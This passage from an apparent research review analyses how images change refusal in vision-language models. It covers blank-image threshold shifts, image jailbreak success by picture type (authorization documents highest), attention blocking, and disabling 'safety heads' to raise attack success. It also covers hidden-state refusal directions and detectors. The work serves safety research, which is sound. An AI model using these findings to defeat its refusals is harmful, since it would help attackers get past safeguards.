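| Mixed, harmful | 87.2% | 95.4% | 96.9% | 96.5% |
| Mixed, harmless | 56.8% | 71.9% | 79.5% | 79.6% |

The two versions have the same architecture, and both turn an image into the same number of tokens at the same place in the input. They differ mainly in their training data, so LLaVA-1.5's design alone can't determine whether an image makes it refuse more or less often.

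*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a likely reason for the Mixed version's strictness. Most of VLGuard's responses to unsafe examples are short refusals that begin with "I'm sorry", and Ding and colleagues suspected that training on them makes a model too cautious about pictures in general. After they trained Qwen2-VL-7B on VLGuard, it refused 17.6% of safe instructions given as text alone, 32.6% when a relevant picture was added and 42.2% when the picture was white.

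That fits the idea that the model learned to refuse when it receives a picture, almost regardless of what the picture shows. But Ding and colleagues applied VLGuard to a finished model, whereas Zong and colleagues mixed it into LLaVA's much larger training set, so the explanation may not fully apply. It also can't explain why a blank image makes the Clean version refuse less. Zhang and colleagues say they don't know why a given model becomes more or less likely to refuse.

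An image can make a model refuse more or less, even with the same weights. InternVL3.5-8B became looser with reasoning off (−0.26) and slightly stricter with reasoning on (+0.15). The direction of the change must therefore depend on how the model produces its answer as well as on what it learned.

### Photographs, more pictures and filler text

The models may have reacted to the blank image because it is an unusual input. To check this, Zhang and colleagues attached the same everyday photograph to every request, then rotated through twenty photographs instead. Across the 22 settings, the shifts in refusal correlated with those from the blank image at 0.97 for the single photograph and 0.93 for the twenty.

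Two models were exceptions. Kimi-VL-A3B-Instruct became much stricter with the blank image (+0.64) but only slightly stricter with the twenty photographs (+0.12). GLM-4.6V-Flash, with reasoning off, hardly changed with the blank image (−0.05) but became less strict with the photographs (−0.54). The picture's appearance evidently matters in these two models, even though none of the pictures was harmful.

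The number of image tokens had little effect on the shift. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a small blank image of 194 tokens produced a shift of +0.76, and a large one of 3,074 tokens produced +0.77. Using four copies of the image instead of one raised the Clean LLaVA's image tokens, including markers, from 579 to about 2,300, and its shift went from −0.84 to −0.81. The Mixed version's shift went from +0.48 to +0.52.

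This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a picture changes refusal by drawing attention away from the words. If each image token kept the same attention score, four copies of a picture would draw much more attention than one, and the effect on refusal should grow too. Each token's score may fall enough to offset the extra copies, or the first image may already produce the full effect. Zhang and colleagues didn't record the attention weights, so their results don't show which of these happens.

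In 17 of the 22 settings, they also replaced the image with neutral filler text of the same token count. Like an image, filler text makes the input longer and draws attention away from the request. The blank image had clearly shifted the threshold in 15 of these settings. In nine of those 15, the filler moved the threshold far less than the image did, and in two it moved the threshold in the opposite direction. In the Clean LLaVA, the filler shifted the threshold by −0.09, about a tenth of the image's effect.

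In the other four settings, the filler had about as much effect as the image or more. This includes Gemma-3-12B, so its stricter behaviour with a picture may just be a reaction to longer input. Input length doesn't explain LLaVA's behaviour well, but dilution of attention remains possible, because 579 filler tokens need not receive the same total attention as 579 image tokens.

### What the picture shows matters too

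Zhang and colleagues used pictures unrelated to the requests. In the study that compared authority documents with danger images, Wang and colleagues made pictures to match each of 272 harmful goals. They combined these with six ways of wording the request and presented the instructions either as text or inside an image, which gave 16,320 inputs per model. GPT-5 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and they counted a score of 4 or more as a successful attack.

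| Picture | Attack success | Change from no picture |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 34.8% | – |
| Nature photograph | 35.5% | +0.7 points |
| Random noise | 35.5% | +0.8 points |
| Blank | 37.0% | +2.2 points |
| Dangerous scene | 43.2% | +8.5 points |
| Person in a professional role | 43.6% | +8.8 points |
| Work scenario | 44.9% | +10.1 points |
| Identity credential | 45.2% | +10.5 points |
| Authorization document | 47.7% | +13.0 points |

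The largest gap is between pictures that relate to the request and pictures that don't. The five relevant kinds have success rates between 43% and 48%, and the three irrelevant kinds are between 35% and 37%. The dangerous scene was the least effective of the relevant pictures, so a picture doesn't need to look harmful to work. The main advantage seems to come from fitting the request, with some further benefit from making it look official.

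Wang and colleagues conclude that visual meaning, rather than the presence of an image, causes most of the increase. The averages support this conclusion, but they seem to cover only four of the study's 16 models. For the five relevant kinds of picture, they match the mean of Step3-VL-10B, Doubao-Seed-2.0-lite, Gemma-3-12B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average change of 2.2 points for a blank image could also result from two of these models becoming stricter and the other two looser.

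Across all 16 models, authorization documents succeeded 46.7% of the time on average and dangerous scenes 45.3%, narrowing the gap from 4.5 points to 1.4. The dangerous scene was more effective in seven of the models. Overall success rates varied far more between models, from 2.2% for GPT-5 to 78.4% for GLM-4.6V. GPT-5 was also the judge, which could have biased its own score in its favor, although its ratings agreed closely with those of human experts.

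The wording of the request had a larger effect than the picture in all 16 models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, jailbreak success varied by 90.8 points between the most and least effective wordings, but by only 3.4 points across the five relevant kinds of picture. Because these wordings were meant to weaken refusal, they may leave less refusal for a blank image to affect, which could be one reason its average effect here is so much smaller than in LLaVA.

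### Does the text decide?

*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that refusal "depends primarily on the text query, not the image". Zhang and colleagues quote this conclusion and call it incorrect. Both groups tested blank images on recent models, and their measurements conflict much less than their conclusions.

Li and colleagues tested ten models on 472 harmful goals, with and without seven kinds of image. They also replaced the harmful request with an unrelated safe one. Refusal depended heavily on the text. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 97.0% of the harmful requests and 2.0% of the safe ones. When a safe request came with a harmful image, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time.

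Changing the picture while keeping the harmful request had a much smaller effect.

| Model | No image | Blank | Ordinary photograph | Harmful picture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 90.9% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 99.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking (9B) | 79.2% | 71.8% | 77.3% | 67.8% |
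| Average of all ten models | 92.6% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.9% |

On average, the blank image lowered refusal by 0.1 points, but the changes in individual models range from −7.4 points in GLM-4.1V to +10.0 in Qwen3-VL-2B, both more than two standard errors from zero. The cancellation is even clearer in Zhang and colleagues' data. Their 22 threshold shifts have an average size of 0.42, but the positive and negative shifts offset each other, so the overall average is −0.01. Looking only at the average would wrongly suggest that blank images have no effect. Li and colleagues report results for every model and point out that Qwen3-VL-2B becomes stricter with any image.

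Their choice of requests is a bigger limitation. They kept a harmful goal only if at least eight of the ten models refused it as plain text. Most models therefore started with refusal rates close to 100% and had hardly any room to become stricter. Such requests are also hard to push below the refusal threshold. If an image lowers a model's tendency to refuse by 0.5 on the *z* scale, refusal falls from 50% to 31% for borderline requests but only from 98% to 94% for obviously harmful ones.

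Both groups tested Qwen3-VL-8B. With a blank image, its refusal of harmful requests rose by 1.5 percentage points in Li and colleagues' test and by 1.6 in Zhang and colleagues'. But its refusal of harmless requests that sound risky, which only Zhang and colleagues tested, rose from 50.3% to 77.6%.

Li and colleagues restrict their conclusion to requests that models reliably refuse. They are right about requests whose intent is obvious, but the conclusion doesn't hold for borderline ones. In the Clean LLaVA, switching from the harmless set to the harmful set raised text-only refusal by 41 points, and adding a blank image to the harmful set lowered it by 32, so the text still mattered more than the image, but not by much.

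Li and colleagues also report a case where the image seems to matter a great deal. When the text prompt was only a request to list the steps of the activity in the image, Gemma-4-31B refused 89.1% of the time with harmful photographs or scenes and 99.5% with harmful text rendered as an image. They take the higher rate for rendered text as a sign that the model responds to words even when they appear in an image. That may be so, but the model also refused most of the time when the image contained no such words.

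### Separating the two effects

In Li and colleagues' table, the change from no image to an ordinary photograph is roughly the effect of having a picture at all, and the change from the photograph to a harmful picture is the effect of the harmful content. For Qwen3-VL-2B, these changes are +13.7 and −3.7 points. The model therefore appears safer with the harmful picture than with text alone, but less safe than with an ordinary photograph.

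The direction of the first part varies across models, while that of the second is nearly consistent. Refusal was lower with the harmful picture than with the ordinary photograph in nine of the ten models, and equal in Gemma-4-31B. The harmful pictures were also relevant to the requests, while the photographs were random, so this difference may again come from relevance more than from harm.

Lee and colleagues compared memes with plain text, so their result combines the effect of having an image with the effect of its content. Nandi and colleagues isolated the effect of content by comparing toxic images with harmless ones. Their attention scores should therefore be compared with the rise in attack success they found in LLaVA-1.5, not with the drop in refusal that Lee and colleagues found in the same model.

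One version of the jailbreak hypothesis is that a picture takes attention from the words that mark a request as dangerous. If that were the only effect, ordinary photographs and blank images should make models refuse less. They did so in the Clean LLaVA, but models became stricter in ten of Zhang and colleagues' 22 settings. The other version is that extra attention carries more of the picture's content into the answer. This could explain the effect of relevant pictures but not of a blank one. Neither can explain why two versions of LLaVA-1.5 react in opposite ways to the same white canvas, unless they also attend to it differently, and nobody has compared their attention.

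## What happens when attention to the image is blocked

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also blocked attention to the image in the Clean and Mixed versions of LLaVA-1.5 and measured the effect on refusal. This method is called attention blocking or attention knockout. *From Senses to Decisions* (2026) found that attention weights didn't reliably show how information moved through a model for sound and video, so it used blocking to trace that movement.

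### How blocking works

Geva and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to study how text-only models recall facts. It makes use of the mask *M*, which already stops each token from attending to later ones. The researcher picks a set *S* of tokens to hide and a set *T* of positions to hide them from, then extends the mask:

$$M_{tj}=\begin{cases}-\infty & \text{if } j>t,\ \text{or if } t\in T \text{ and } j\in S\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

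The softmax then divides every remaining weight by 1 − *s*, where *s* was the image's share of the attention. In the earlier example with one image token and two words, the weights were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the image token roughly triples the words' weights, to 0.73 and 0.27. In LLaVA's deep layers, where the image gets about 3% of the attention, the remaining weights would grow by only about 3%.

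This rule is exact only at the first blocked layer. From the next layer on, the hidden states differ from those of the unaltered model, so the queries and keys differ too.

The image tokens stay in the input, so the blocked and unblocked runs have the same length and token positions. Deleting them would make a LLaVA-1.5 input 576 tokens shorter and give every later token a lower position number. The language model also uses these numbers, so any change in refusal could then come from the new positions.

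A researcher also has to decide which links to cut, because information from the picture can reach the answer directly or through the words of the request. One version of the block in *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) cuts only the direct route, in every head. It leaves attention between text tokens alone and keeps what was already computed at the request's tokens. A block that starts partway through the layers can also miss information that earlier layers have already moved out of the image tokens.

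### Where image information moves in ordinary tasks

In their study of cross-modal information flow, Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked attention in four LLaVA models. They used six types of question about photographs, such as whether a door is made of wood or metal, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer. A drop from 0.80 to 0.32, for example, is a change of −60%.

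Most of the results come from LLaVA-1.5-13B. Blocking the last input position's attention to the image hardly changed the answer's probability for most types of question. Blocking its attention to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30%, mainly in the middle layers. Blocking the question tokens' attention to the image had the largest effect, lowering the probability by about 60% on average around layers 0 to 4, and by about 21% around layer 10 for four of the six question types.

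The early drop came mostly from blocking attention to patches that didn't contain the objects in the question, and the later drop from blocking attention to patches that did. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues conclude that general information about the picture moves to the question tokens first, followed by the details needed to answer, and that the result then moves from the question tokens to the last position. They found the same order in the other three models, although the first drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

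The image tokens seem to be unnecessary in the later layers. When the researchers removed them from the last 20 layers of LLaVA-1.6-13B, the model lost no accuracy and ran in about 40% less time.

*What's in the Image?* (Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel, 2024) used a more open task, asking InternVL2-76B, a much larger model, to describe 80 photographs. GPT-4 then compared the objects in the model's normal description of each photograph with those in its description under blocking. The resulting F1 score falls when original objects are missing or new ones appear. Even descriptions that blocking had barely affected scored only about 0.8, because it is often unclear what counts as the same object.

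Hiding the image from the answer but not from the request gave a score of 0.4. The model could still name the main objects, using only the image information that had already passed to the words "describe the image", but it left out details such as a smartphone or a tube of toothpaste. Hiding the image from the request instead reduced the score to zero, even though the answer could still attend to every image patch.

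When attention to the image was blocked, the model's replies included "I'm sorry" repeated over and over and a statement that it couldn't describe images. This matters for research on refusal because blocking attention can produce an apology that has nothing to do with danger.

Kaduri and colleagues found that access to the image mattered most in the middle layers. With access only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total, InternVL2's descriptions scored between 0.75 and 0.81. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the important range was layers 4 to 20, about half of the total. The large early drop in LLaVA-1.5-13B is compatible with this, because the nine-layer window centred on layer 4 extends to layer 8 and so overlaps with that range. The early drop was also smaller in the 7B model, the LLaVA model that Kaduri and colleagues tested.

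The studies differ more about the direct route, which hardly mattered for short answers but mattered a lot for descriptions. A question about a door specifies which details to extract, while "describe the image" doesn't. A jailbreak could involve both cases. A harmful answer that draws on the picture's content is more like a description. The first word of a refusal is a short answer, so the request's tokens may already contain everything about the picture that affects it. If so, direct attention from the last input position to the image would be a poor guide to whether LLaVA refuses, and attention from the request to the image would be a better one.

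### Blocking attention to a blank image

Zhang, Feng and colleagues tested how the most thorough version of the block affects refusal. In every layer, they stopped every position after a blank image from attending to the image tokens. A judge model then labeled the answers, as in their main experiment. Three models received 659 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones. The other two received only 100 of the harmless requests.

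The last column of the table gives the fraction of the image's effect that blocking undid. A value above 100% means refusal went past its text-only level.

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Image blocked | Effect of the image | Effect of blocking | Share undone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LLaVA Clean, harmful | 61.1% | 29.2% | 55.0% | −31.9 | +25.8 | 81% |
| LLaVA Clean, harmless | 20.0% | 4.6% | 9.1% | −15.5 | +4.6 | 30% |
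| LLaVA Mixed, harmful | 87.0% | 95.6% | 91.0% | +8.5 | −4.6 | 54% |
| LLaVA Mixed, harmless | 54.3% | 67.8% | 62.5% | +13.5 | −5.3 | 39% |
| MiMo-VL, harmful | 93.9% | 67.9% | 96.0% | −26.0 | +28.1 | 108% |
| MiMo-VL, harmless | 42.6% | 19.9% | 52.7% | −22.8 | +32.8 | 144% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46% | 82% | 55% | +36 | −27 | 75% |
| Kimi-VL, harmless | 10% | 26% | 17% | +16 | −9 | 56%, unclear |

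In the Clean LLaVA, the blank image lowered refusal of harmful requests by 31.9 percentage points, and blocking attention to the image restored 25.8 of those points, or about 81%. For harmless requests, blocking restored only 4.6 of 15.5 points. Part of this gap comes from measuring in percentage points, which understates changes near zero. On the *z* scale used for the refusal threshold, blocking undid 81% of the shift for harmful requests and 41% for harmless ones, so a real difference remains.

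Across the two sets together, the Clean version's threshold was 0.28 with text only, 1.12 with the image and 0.60 with the image blocked, so blocking moved it about 61% of the way back to the text-only value. The separation between the two kinds of request, *d*′, was 1.12 with text only and 1.14 with the image, but rose to 1.46 with the image blocked. The increase is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. With the image blocked, the model refused less than it did with plain text but was better at picking out the harmful requests.

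The Mixed version's threshold moved in the opposite direction, about 54% of the way back. Attention to the picture therefore causes much of the change in both versions, even though the picture makes one looser and the other stricter.

When attention to the image was blocked, the Mixed version refused less often. This is a problem for the idea that a picture weakens refusal by taking attention away from the words. Blocking returns that attention to the text in both versions, so if more attention to the text always meant more refusal, both should have refused more often. The returned attention might go mostly to attention sinks in the system prompt, leaving the dangerous words with little more than before. But then the picture wouldn't have been taking much attention from those words in the first place.

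#### The newer models

In MiMo-VL and Qwen3-VL-8B, the image comes after the request, so it can't change the request's hidden states. Only the last few input tokens and the answer can attend to the image. Blocking their attention to it removed all or most of the image's effect, so the image must act through them.

In the Qwen result, the blank image made the model refuse 37 harmless requests that it had answered as plain text. Under the block, it answered 27 of these again, but only three of the 45 requests that it had refused both with and without the image. If blocking had simply made the model less likely to refuse anything, it should have answered more of those 45. This check isn't perfect, because the 37 are probably borderline cases that any disturbance could flip.

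The researchers also blocked attention to the image in Qwen's 36 layers, nine layers at a time. Refusal fell by 10 points when they blocked layers 0 to 8 or 9 to 17, and by 15 points when they blocked layers 18 to 26. Blocking the last nine layers raised it by 2 points, which could easily be chance. As in the question-answering studies, attention to the image seems unnecessary in the late layers.

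The first three effects add up to 35 points, more than the 27 from blocking every layer at once. With only 100 requests, this difference is too small to support the conclusion that the layers work in sequence, though it is what one would expect if blocking attention at any stage also disrupted the later ones.

Kimi-VL again answered 13 of the 18 requests it had newly refused, but its total refusals fell by only nine, so at least four other requests must have changed from answered to refused. The 95% interval for the change runs from −17.9 to −0.1 points, which just excludes zero, but an exact test gave *p* = 0.078. Zhang, Feng and colleagues don't count this as a clear effect.

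### The part that blocking leaves

With attention to the image blocked, MiMo-VL refused 52.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 42.6% when they were given as plain text. Qwen's rate was also 9 points above its text-only level. The researchers point out that the image's content can't explain these differences, because the block prevents it from affecting the answer. They suggest that the cause could be the later tokens' shifted positions or the block itself, but they have no control that separates the two.

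The same reasoning should apply to LLaVA, where the researchers leave the remaining effect unexplained. Tokens before the image can't attend to it because of the causal mask, and tokens after it can't because of the block. A complete block should therefore reproduce the text-only calculation almost exactly. The softmax distributes each text token's attention over the text tokens as if the image tokens weren't there, so only the position numbers and any visible markers around the image should differ.

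One control would be to give the model plain text but skip 576 position numbers where the image would have been. If the Clean LLaVA then refused about 55% of the harmful requests, the gap in positions would explain the difference from 61.1%. If it still refused 61.1%, the cause would have to be the markers or a detail of how the researchers implemented the block.

There is already some evidence that the gap did not cause the shift of about 0.32 that remained under blocking. Neutral filler text of the same length also pushes the request to later positions, but it loosened the Clean version's threshold by only 0.09. The gap could still be the cause if attending to the filler made the model stricter and hid most of the gap's effect, but that seems like a lot to assume.

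This uncertainty affects the comparison with plain text more than the comparison between the blocked and unblocked image. The blocked and unblocked inputs have the same tokens in the same positions, so the 25.8-point difference between them is good evidence that attending to the image matters.

### Why this doesn't test the jailbreak hypothesis

Blocking attention to the image is a much larger change than the one in the hypothesis, and a small change might have no effect. Suppose any noticeable image input moves the refusal threshold by the same amount, like a switch. Cutting the image's share of attention from 0.20 to 0 would then restore refusal, but raising it from 0.20 to 0.25 would have no effect. In both LLaVA versions, four copies of the blank image had nearly the same effect as one, which fits a switch better than a steady increase.

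Zhang, Feng and colleagues also used a blank canvas rather than toxic images or memes, so this test can't show whether harmful content acts through the same links. To support the hypothesis, blocking attention to the image would have to remove the increase in attack success that Nandi and colleagues found in LLaVA-1.5 when toxic images replaced harmless ones.

In LLaVA, the image comes before the request, so the block stops both the request and the answer from attending to the image. The image might change how the model interprets the request, or it might affect the final positions directly. Kaduri and colleagues' separate blocks for the request and the answer could distinguish these possibilities.

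This experiment most resembles the third of the four tests proposed earlier for the jailbreak hypothesis, which checks whether altering attention changes the outcome. A very large alteration did change the outcome for one harmless picture.

### Disabling individual attention heads

Blocking hides certain tokens from every head. Other researchers have instead disabled a few heads and left all the tokens accessible, to test whether refusal depends on a small part of the attention mechanism. The two ways to disable a head have very different effects.

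Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, compared them in text-only models. A head uses its queries and keys to set the attention weights, and its values to produce the output. If the queries or keys are multiplied by a tiny number, all the scores become nearly zero and the softmax gives every accessible token the same weight:

$$A_{ij}=\frac{1}{i}\quad\text{for } j\leq i$$

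The tenth token, for example, gives an attention weight of 0.1 to itself and to each of the nine tokens before it. The head still has an output, but it is now a plain average of the values of all the tokens it can attend to. If the values are multiplied by a tiny number instead, the head attends to the same tokens as before but adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

Zhou and colleagues chose which attention heads to disable by measuring how much the model's internal response to harmful requests changed without each one. They then disabled one to five heads at a time in Llama-2-7B-chat. The table shows the average rise in attack success on two sets of harmful requests, with heads chosen either for the whole set or separately for each request.

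| What the researchers changed | How they chose the heads | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Attention, made uniform | For the whole set | +68 points | +63 points |
| Output, shrunk to almost nothing | For the whole set | +2 points | 0 points |
| Attention, made uniform | For each request | +46 points | +50 points |
| Output, shrunk to almost nothing | For each request | +22 points | +30 points |

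Spreading a head's attention evenly was much more damaging than silencing the head, possibly because other heads can make up for a missing output, while an average of irrelevant tokens passes misleading information to later layers. However, the two methods selected almost entirely different heads, so the table doesn't compare the two treatments on the same heads.

Most of the 1,024 heads made little difference on their own. When Zhou and colleagues picked the most important head for each request and made its attention uniform, attack success rose from 4% to 64% in Llama-2 and from 27% to 55% in Vicuna-7B, the language model that LLaVA-1.5-7B is built on. The two models come from the same base model, and their important heads overlapped considerably. LLaVA may well have inherited some of these heads, although its own training could have changed what they do.

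These models could still do other tasks fairly well, so general damage doesn't fully explain the loss of refusal. Disabling more than about three heads sometimes lowered attack success again because the models began to produce nonsense, which the researchers counted as a failed attack.

Later evidence also suggests that silencing a head has a different effect from changing where it attends. In *Attention Is Where You Attack* (2026), silencing up to 20 safety-related heads reversed at most one refusal in each of three text-only models, whereas redirecting attention often led to compliance.

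### Safety-related heads in vision-language models

Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Spot Risks Before Speaking!*, used a different method to look for such heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B. They recorded each head's output at the last input position and trained a simple classifier on it to separate harmful inputs from safe ones. With 10% of the data for training, the classifiers for more than half of the heads were over 80% accurate. With only two training examples, the classifiers for just a few heads still exceeded 80%, and the researchers called these heads "safety heads".

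A classifier shows that a head's output contains information about harm, but the model might not use it. Zheng and colleagues therefore silenced 32 of these heads. The refusal rate fell by 15%, while the score on a general ability test barely changed. Silencing 32 random heads made the model give irrelevant answers.

The random heads are a weak control because removing them did much more general damage than removing the safety heads. The description of the results is also inconsistent. In one passage, refusals rise as more safety heads are removed, which would contradict the main claim. A second experiment, which used images altered to provoke harmful answers, gave clearer results. The attack success rate was 65.1% in the original model, 70.8% with 16 safety heads removed, 69.9% with 32 removed and 93.4% with 64 removed. Removing 64 heads lowered the general ability score only from 30.8 to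 29.3.

The researchers also counted safety heads under three conditions. LLaVA had fewer safety heads when it received an image than when it received only text, and its refusal rate was 24% lower. After safety training with VLGuard, the number of safety heads increased and refusal rose from 41.9% to 81.3%. Three conditions can't show that losing safety heads weakens refusal. An image could lower refusal in some other way while also making harm harder to detect from the heads' outputs.

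In *Self-Aware Safety Augmentation*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) followed Zhou and colleagues in making attention uniform. They used 100 harmful inputs that included pictures and that the model had refused, along with 100 ordinary questions about photographs. They ranked attention heads by how much disabling each one changed the model's final hidden states, then excluded any that also ranked highly for the ordinary questions.

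Disabling the top five heads raised attack success on previously refused inputs by 59% in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 67% in MiniGPT-v2. The average across three models was 47%, which implies only about 15% for the third, Qwen-VL. Most of the important heads were in the early layers, where LLaVA also gives the image the most attention. However, the experiment doesn't show whether these heads attend to the image.

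These increases may overstate the effect. The model had previously refused all the inputs, so attack success started at zero and any disturbance could only raise it. Attacks on LLaVA succeeded almost 98% of the time on the researchers' main test set, so the refused inputs were a small and unusual group. The researchers also scored the answers by phrase matching, so nonsense could count as compliance. Making attention uniform in five random heads from the same layers would show how much of the increase is specific to the chosen heads.

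This experiment is still relevant to the jailbreak hypothesis, because a head with uniform attention weights every token equally and most of LLaVA's input tokens usually come from the image. With 35 system-prompt tokens, 576 image tokens and a 40-token request, such a head gives the image about 88% of its attention at the last input position. Refusals might therefore have dropped because more attention went to the image, but they could equally have dropped because less went to particular words or to the attention sinks.

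Li, Ren and Zhu (2026) report in *Seeing No Evil* that attacks designed to redirect a vision-language model's attention can succeed. This doesn't show that ordinary memes work the same way, because an attacker can engineer a much more specific shift in attention than a meme is likely to cause.

An average over heads could easily hide a change in the few heads that determine whether the model refuses. If making attention uniform in five heads raised the image's share of attention in each from 3% to 88%, the average over all 1,024 heads would rise by only about 0.4 percentage points.

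## Explanations that rest on hidden states

The main alternative to the attention hypothesis is that the image moves the hidden state at the last input position away from the region where the model's safety training triggers a refusal. The model computes the first word of its answer from this hidden state, so an image can turn "I'm sorry" into a helpful reply only by changing that state.

### What plots of hidden states show

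Nandi and colleagues recorded the last token's hidden state at every layer of LLaVA-1.5 and plotted each one in two dimensions. With text alone, harmful and harmless requests overlapped at the first layer, formed clusters by the third and were mostly distinct from the seventh onward. With images alone, toxic images separated from harmless ones only at around layer 23, and memes at around layer 22.

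Nandi and colleagues then combined requests with images. The points for harmless and toxic images merged at layer 6 when the request was safe, but at layer 2 when it was unsafe. They conclude that the model can distinguish harmful from harmless input when it gets text or an image alone, but loses much of this ability when it gets both.

The plots don't quite show that, because the requests in each combined plot were all safe or all unsafe, and only the type of picture varied. The merged points suggest that the picture's harmfulness no longer made a visible difference, but they don't show whether the model could still recognise a harmful request. The model should refuse an unsafe request with either picture, so similar hidden states aren't necessarily a failure. The requests also differ from one another, and those differences could easily hide a smaller difference between pictures.

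Guo and colleagues compared safe and unsafe instructions in three LLaVA models and the language models they were built on. The language models showed a clear boundary between the two kinds of instruction. The LLaVA models kept most of this boundary when the input was text only, but much less of it when the input included an image.

Guo and colleagues' method could have produced this result by itself. They averaged the last layer's hidden states over the text tokens when there was no picture, but over both text and image tokens when there was one. With a 40-token instruction and 576 image tokens, the text makes up 40/616, or 6.5%, of the average. LLaVA normally puts the image first, so the image tokens' hidden states are the same whichever instruction follows. Averaging therefore shrinks the difference between a safe and an unsafe instruction for the same picture to about a fifteenth, and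 their points in the plots would nearly coincide even if the model distinguished the instructions perfectly. Guo and colleagues mention that unsafe points cover the safe ones in three of their nine plots, apparently the three with pictures.

More generally, a two-dimensional plot can hide a difference that the model uses, whether it is made with principal component analysis (PCA) or t-SNE. A hidden state in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,096 entries, and a plot discards almost all of that information. PCA, a common method, keeps the two directions in which the points vary most. Guo and colleagues used t-SNE, which is designed to keep neighbouring points close together.

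A classifier trained on the full hidden states is a better check. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one to sort inputs with images into three groups: harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. The classifier was almost perfect in the middle and deep layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. They conclude that the model recognises the harmful request but fails to refuse.

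Some of this accuracy may come from differences in style, because the harmless examples were from LLaVA's own training data and the harmful ones from safety benchmarks. This is less of a problem for the split between refused and answered harmful requests. Wei and colleagues also point out that many harmful answers contained safety warnings, but their list of warning phrases includes "please note that" and "it is crucial to", which could appear in any instructions.

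### Measuring a shift along a direction

To measure how far an image moves a hidden state towards compliance, researchers first need a direction that represents compliance. Wei and colleagues take harmful requests with pictures and average the hidden states of those the model answered (*μ*ₐ) and those it refused (*μ*ᵣ). The direction is the difference between these means, scaled to length 1:

$$d=\frac{\mu_a-\mu_r}{\lVert\mu_a-\mu_r\rVert}$$

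The image's total shift is the hidden state with the image minus the hidden state for the same text without it. The part that points towards compliance is the projection of this shift onto *d*:

$$\Delta h=h(\text{image, text})-h(\text{text}),\qquad s=\Delta h\cdot d$$

For example, suppose hidden states had only two entries, with a mean of (1, 1) for refused requests and (4, 5) for answered ones. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *d* = (0.6, 0.8). If an image moves a request from (1, 2) to (3, 3), the shift is (2, 1), and its projection onto *d* is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2*d* from (3, 3) gives (1.8, 1.4). The subtraction removes the movement towards compliance and keeps the rest of the image's effect.

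Other researchers use different contrasts, and the choice of contrast affects what an experiment can prove. Liu and colleagues compare the same request with and without a meaningless image, so their direction represents the effect of having an image and doesn't depend on whether the model refused.

### Does the hidden state move when refusal does?

Liu and colleagues made PCA plots of hidden states from LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, a similar model. Inputs with images formed a separate cluster from text-only inputs, even when the image was blank or covered in noise. Liu and colleagues propose that safety training works only in the region that text occupies, so an image weakens refusal by moving the hidden state out of that region.

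Distance from text can't be the whole explanation, because a blank image made many of Zhang and colleagues' models stricter. The effect must also depend on where the image moves the hidden state.

Wei and colleagues account for this in their projection. They added varying amounts of noise to pictures related to harmful requests. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the shift towards compliance and the attack success rate both rose as the pictures became clearer. Pictures that also contained harmful words had the largest effect.

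A clearer picture is both more relevant to the request and more visibly harmful, so this result doesn't show which property matters. Their second test bears on relevance. For each request, they ranked five generated pictures by how well each matched the text. Better matches produced larger shifts and more successful attacks. This agrees with the benchmark results in which pictures that fit the request were more effective than unrelated ones.

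The hidden state's position along *d* also predicted whether the model answered or refused individual harmful requests, with an AUROC above 0.85 in the middle and deep layers. None of the attention studies reports a comparable result for jailbreaks.

In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for a refusal signal by using the model's output layer to convert each hidden state into scores for every word in the vocabulary. They then measured how closely these scores aligned with a list of words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unfortunately". The signal was strong for direct harmful requests but weaker for jailbreak prompts, where the request is phrased indirectly. It also peaked in later layers for jailbreak prompts, and adding a generated picture moved the peak later still.

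Jiang and colleagues attribute the delay to the extra work of combining picture and text. But direct requests kept a strong signal even with a matching picture, so the indirect wording seems to account for much of the difference. They report a strong correlation between late peaks and attack success, based on comparing only a few types of prompt.

The signal works well as a detector. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, it separated jailbreak prompts with pictures from ordinary picture questions with an AUROC of 0.997 for one set of jailbreaks and 0.846 for another. It only flags prompts and doesn't correct the model's answers, so its drawback is false alarms. The test compares quite different kinds of prompt, so it doesn't show whether the signal can predict which jailbreak attempts will succeed.

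Zhang and colleagues tested the link to refusal more directly. They took a direction in the hidden states at the last input token that separates refused text-only requests from answered ones, and called the hidden state's position along it the refusal signal. They estimated from the text-only requests how refusal depends on this signal, then predicted how much refusal should change when a blank image moves it. All the requests in this test were harmless but sounded risky.

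| Model | Observed change in refusal, points | Change predicted from the refusal signal |
|---|---:|---:|
| LLaVA-1.5 Clean | −16.6 | −13.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 Mixed | +15.2 | −0.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +27.6 | +15.4 |
| MiMo-VL | −23.7 | −50.8 |
| Kimi-VL | +19.0 | −2.1 |

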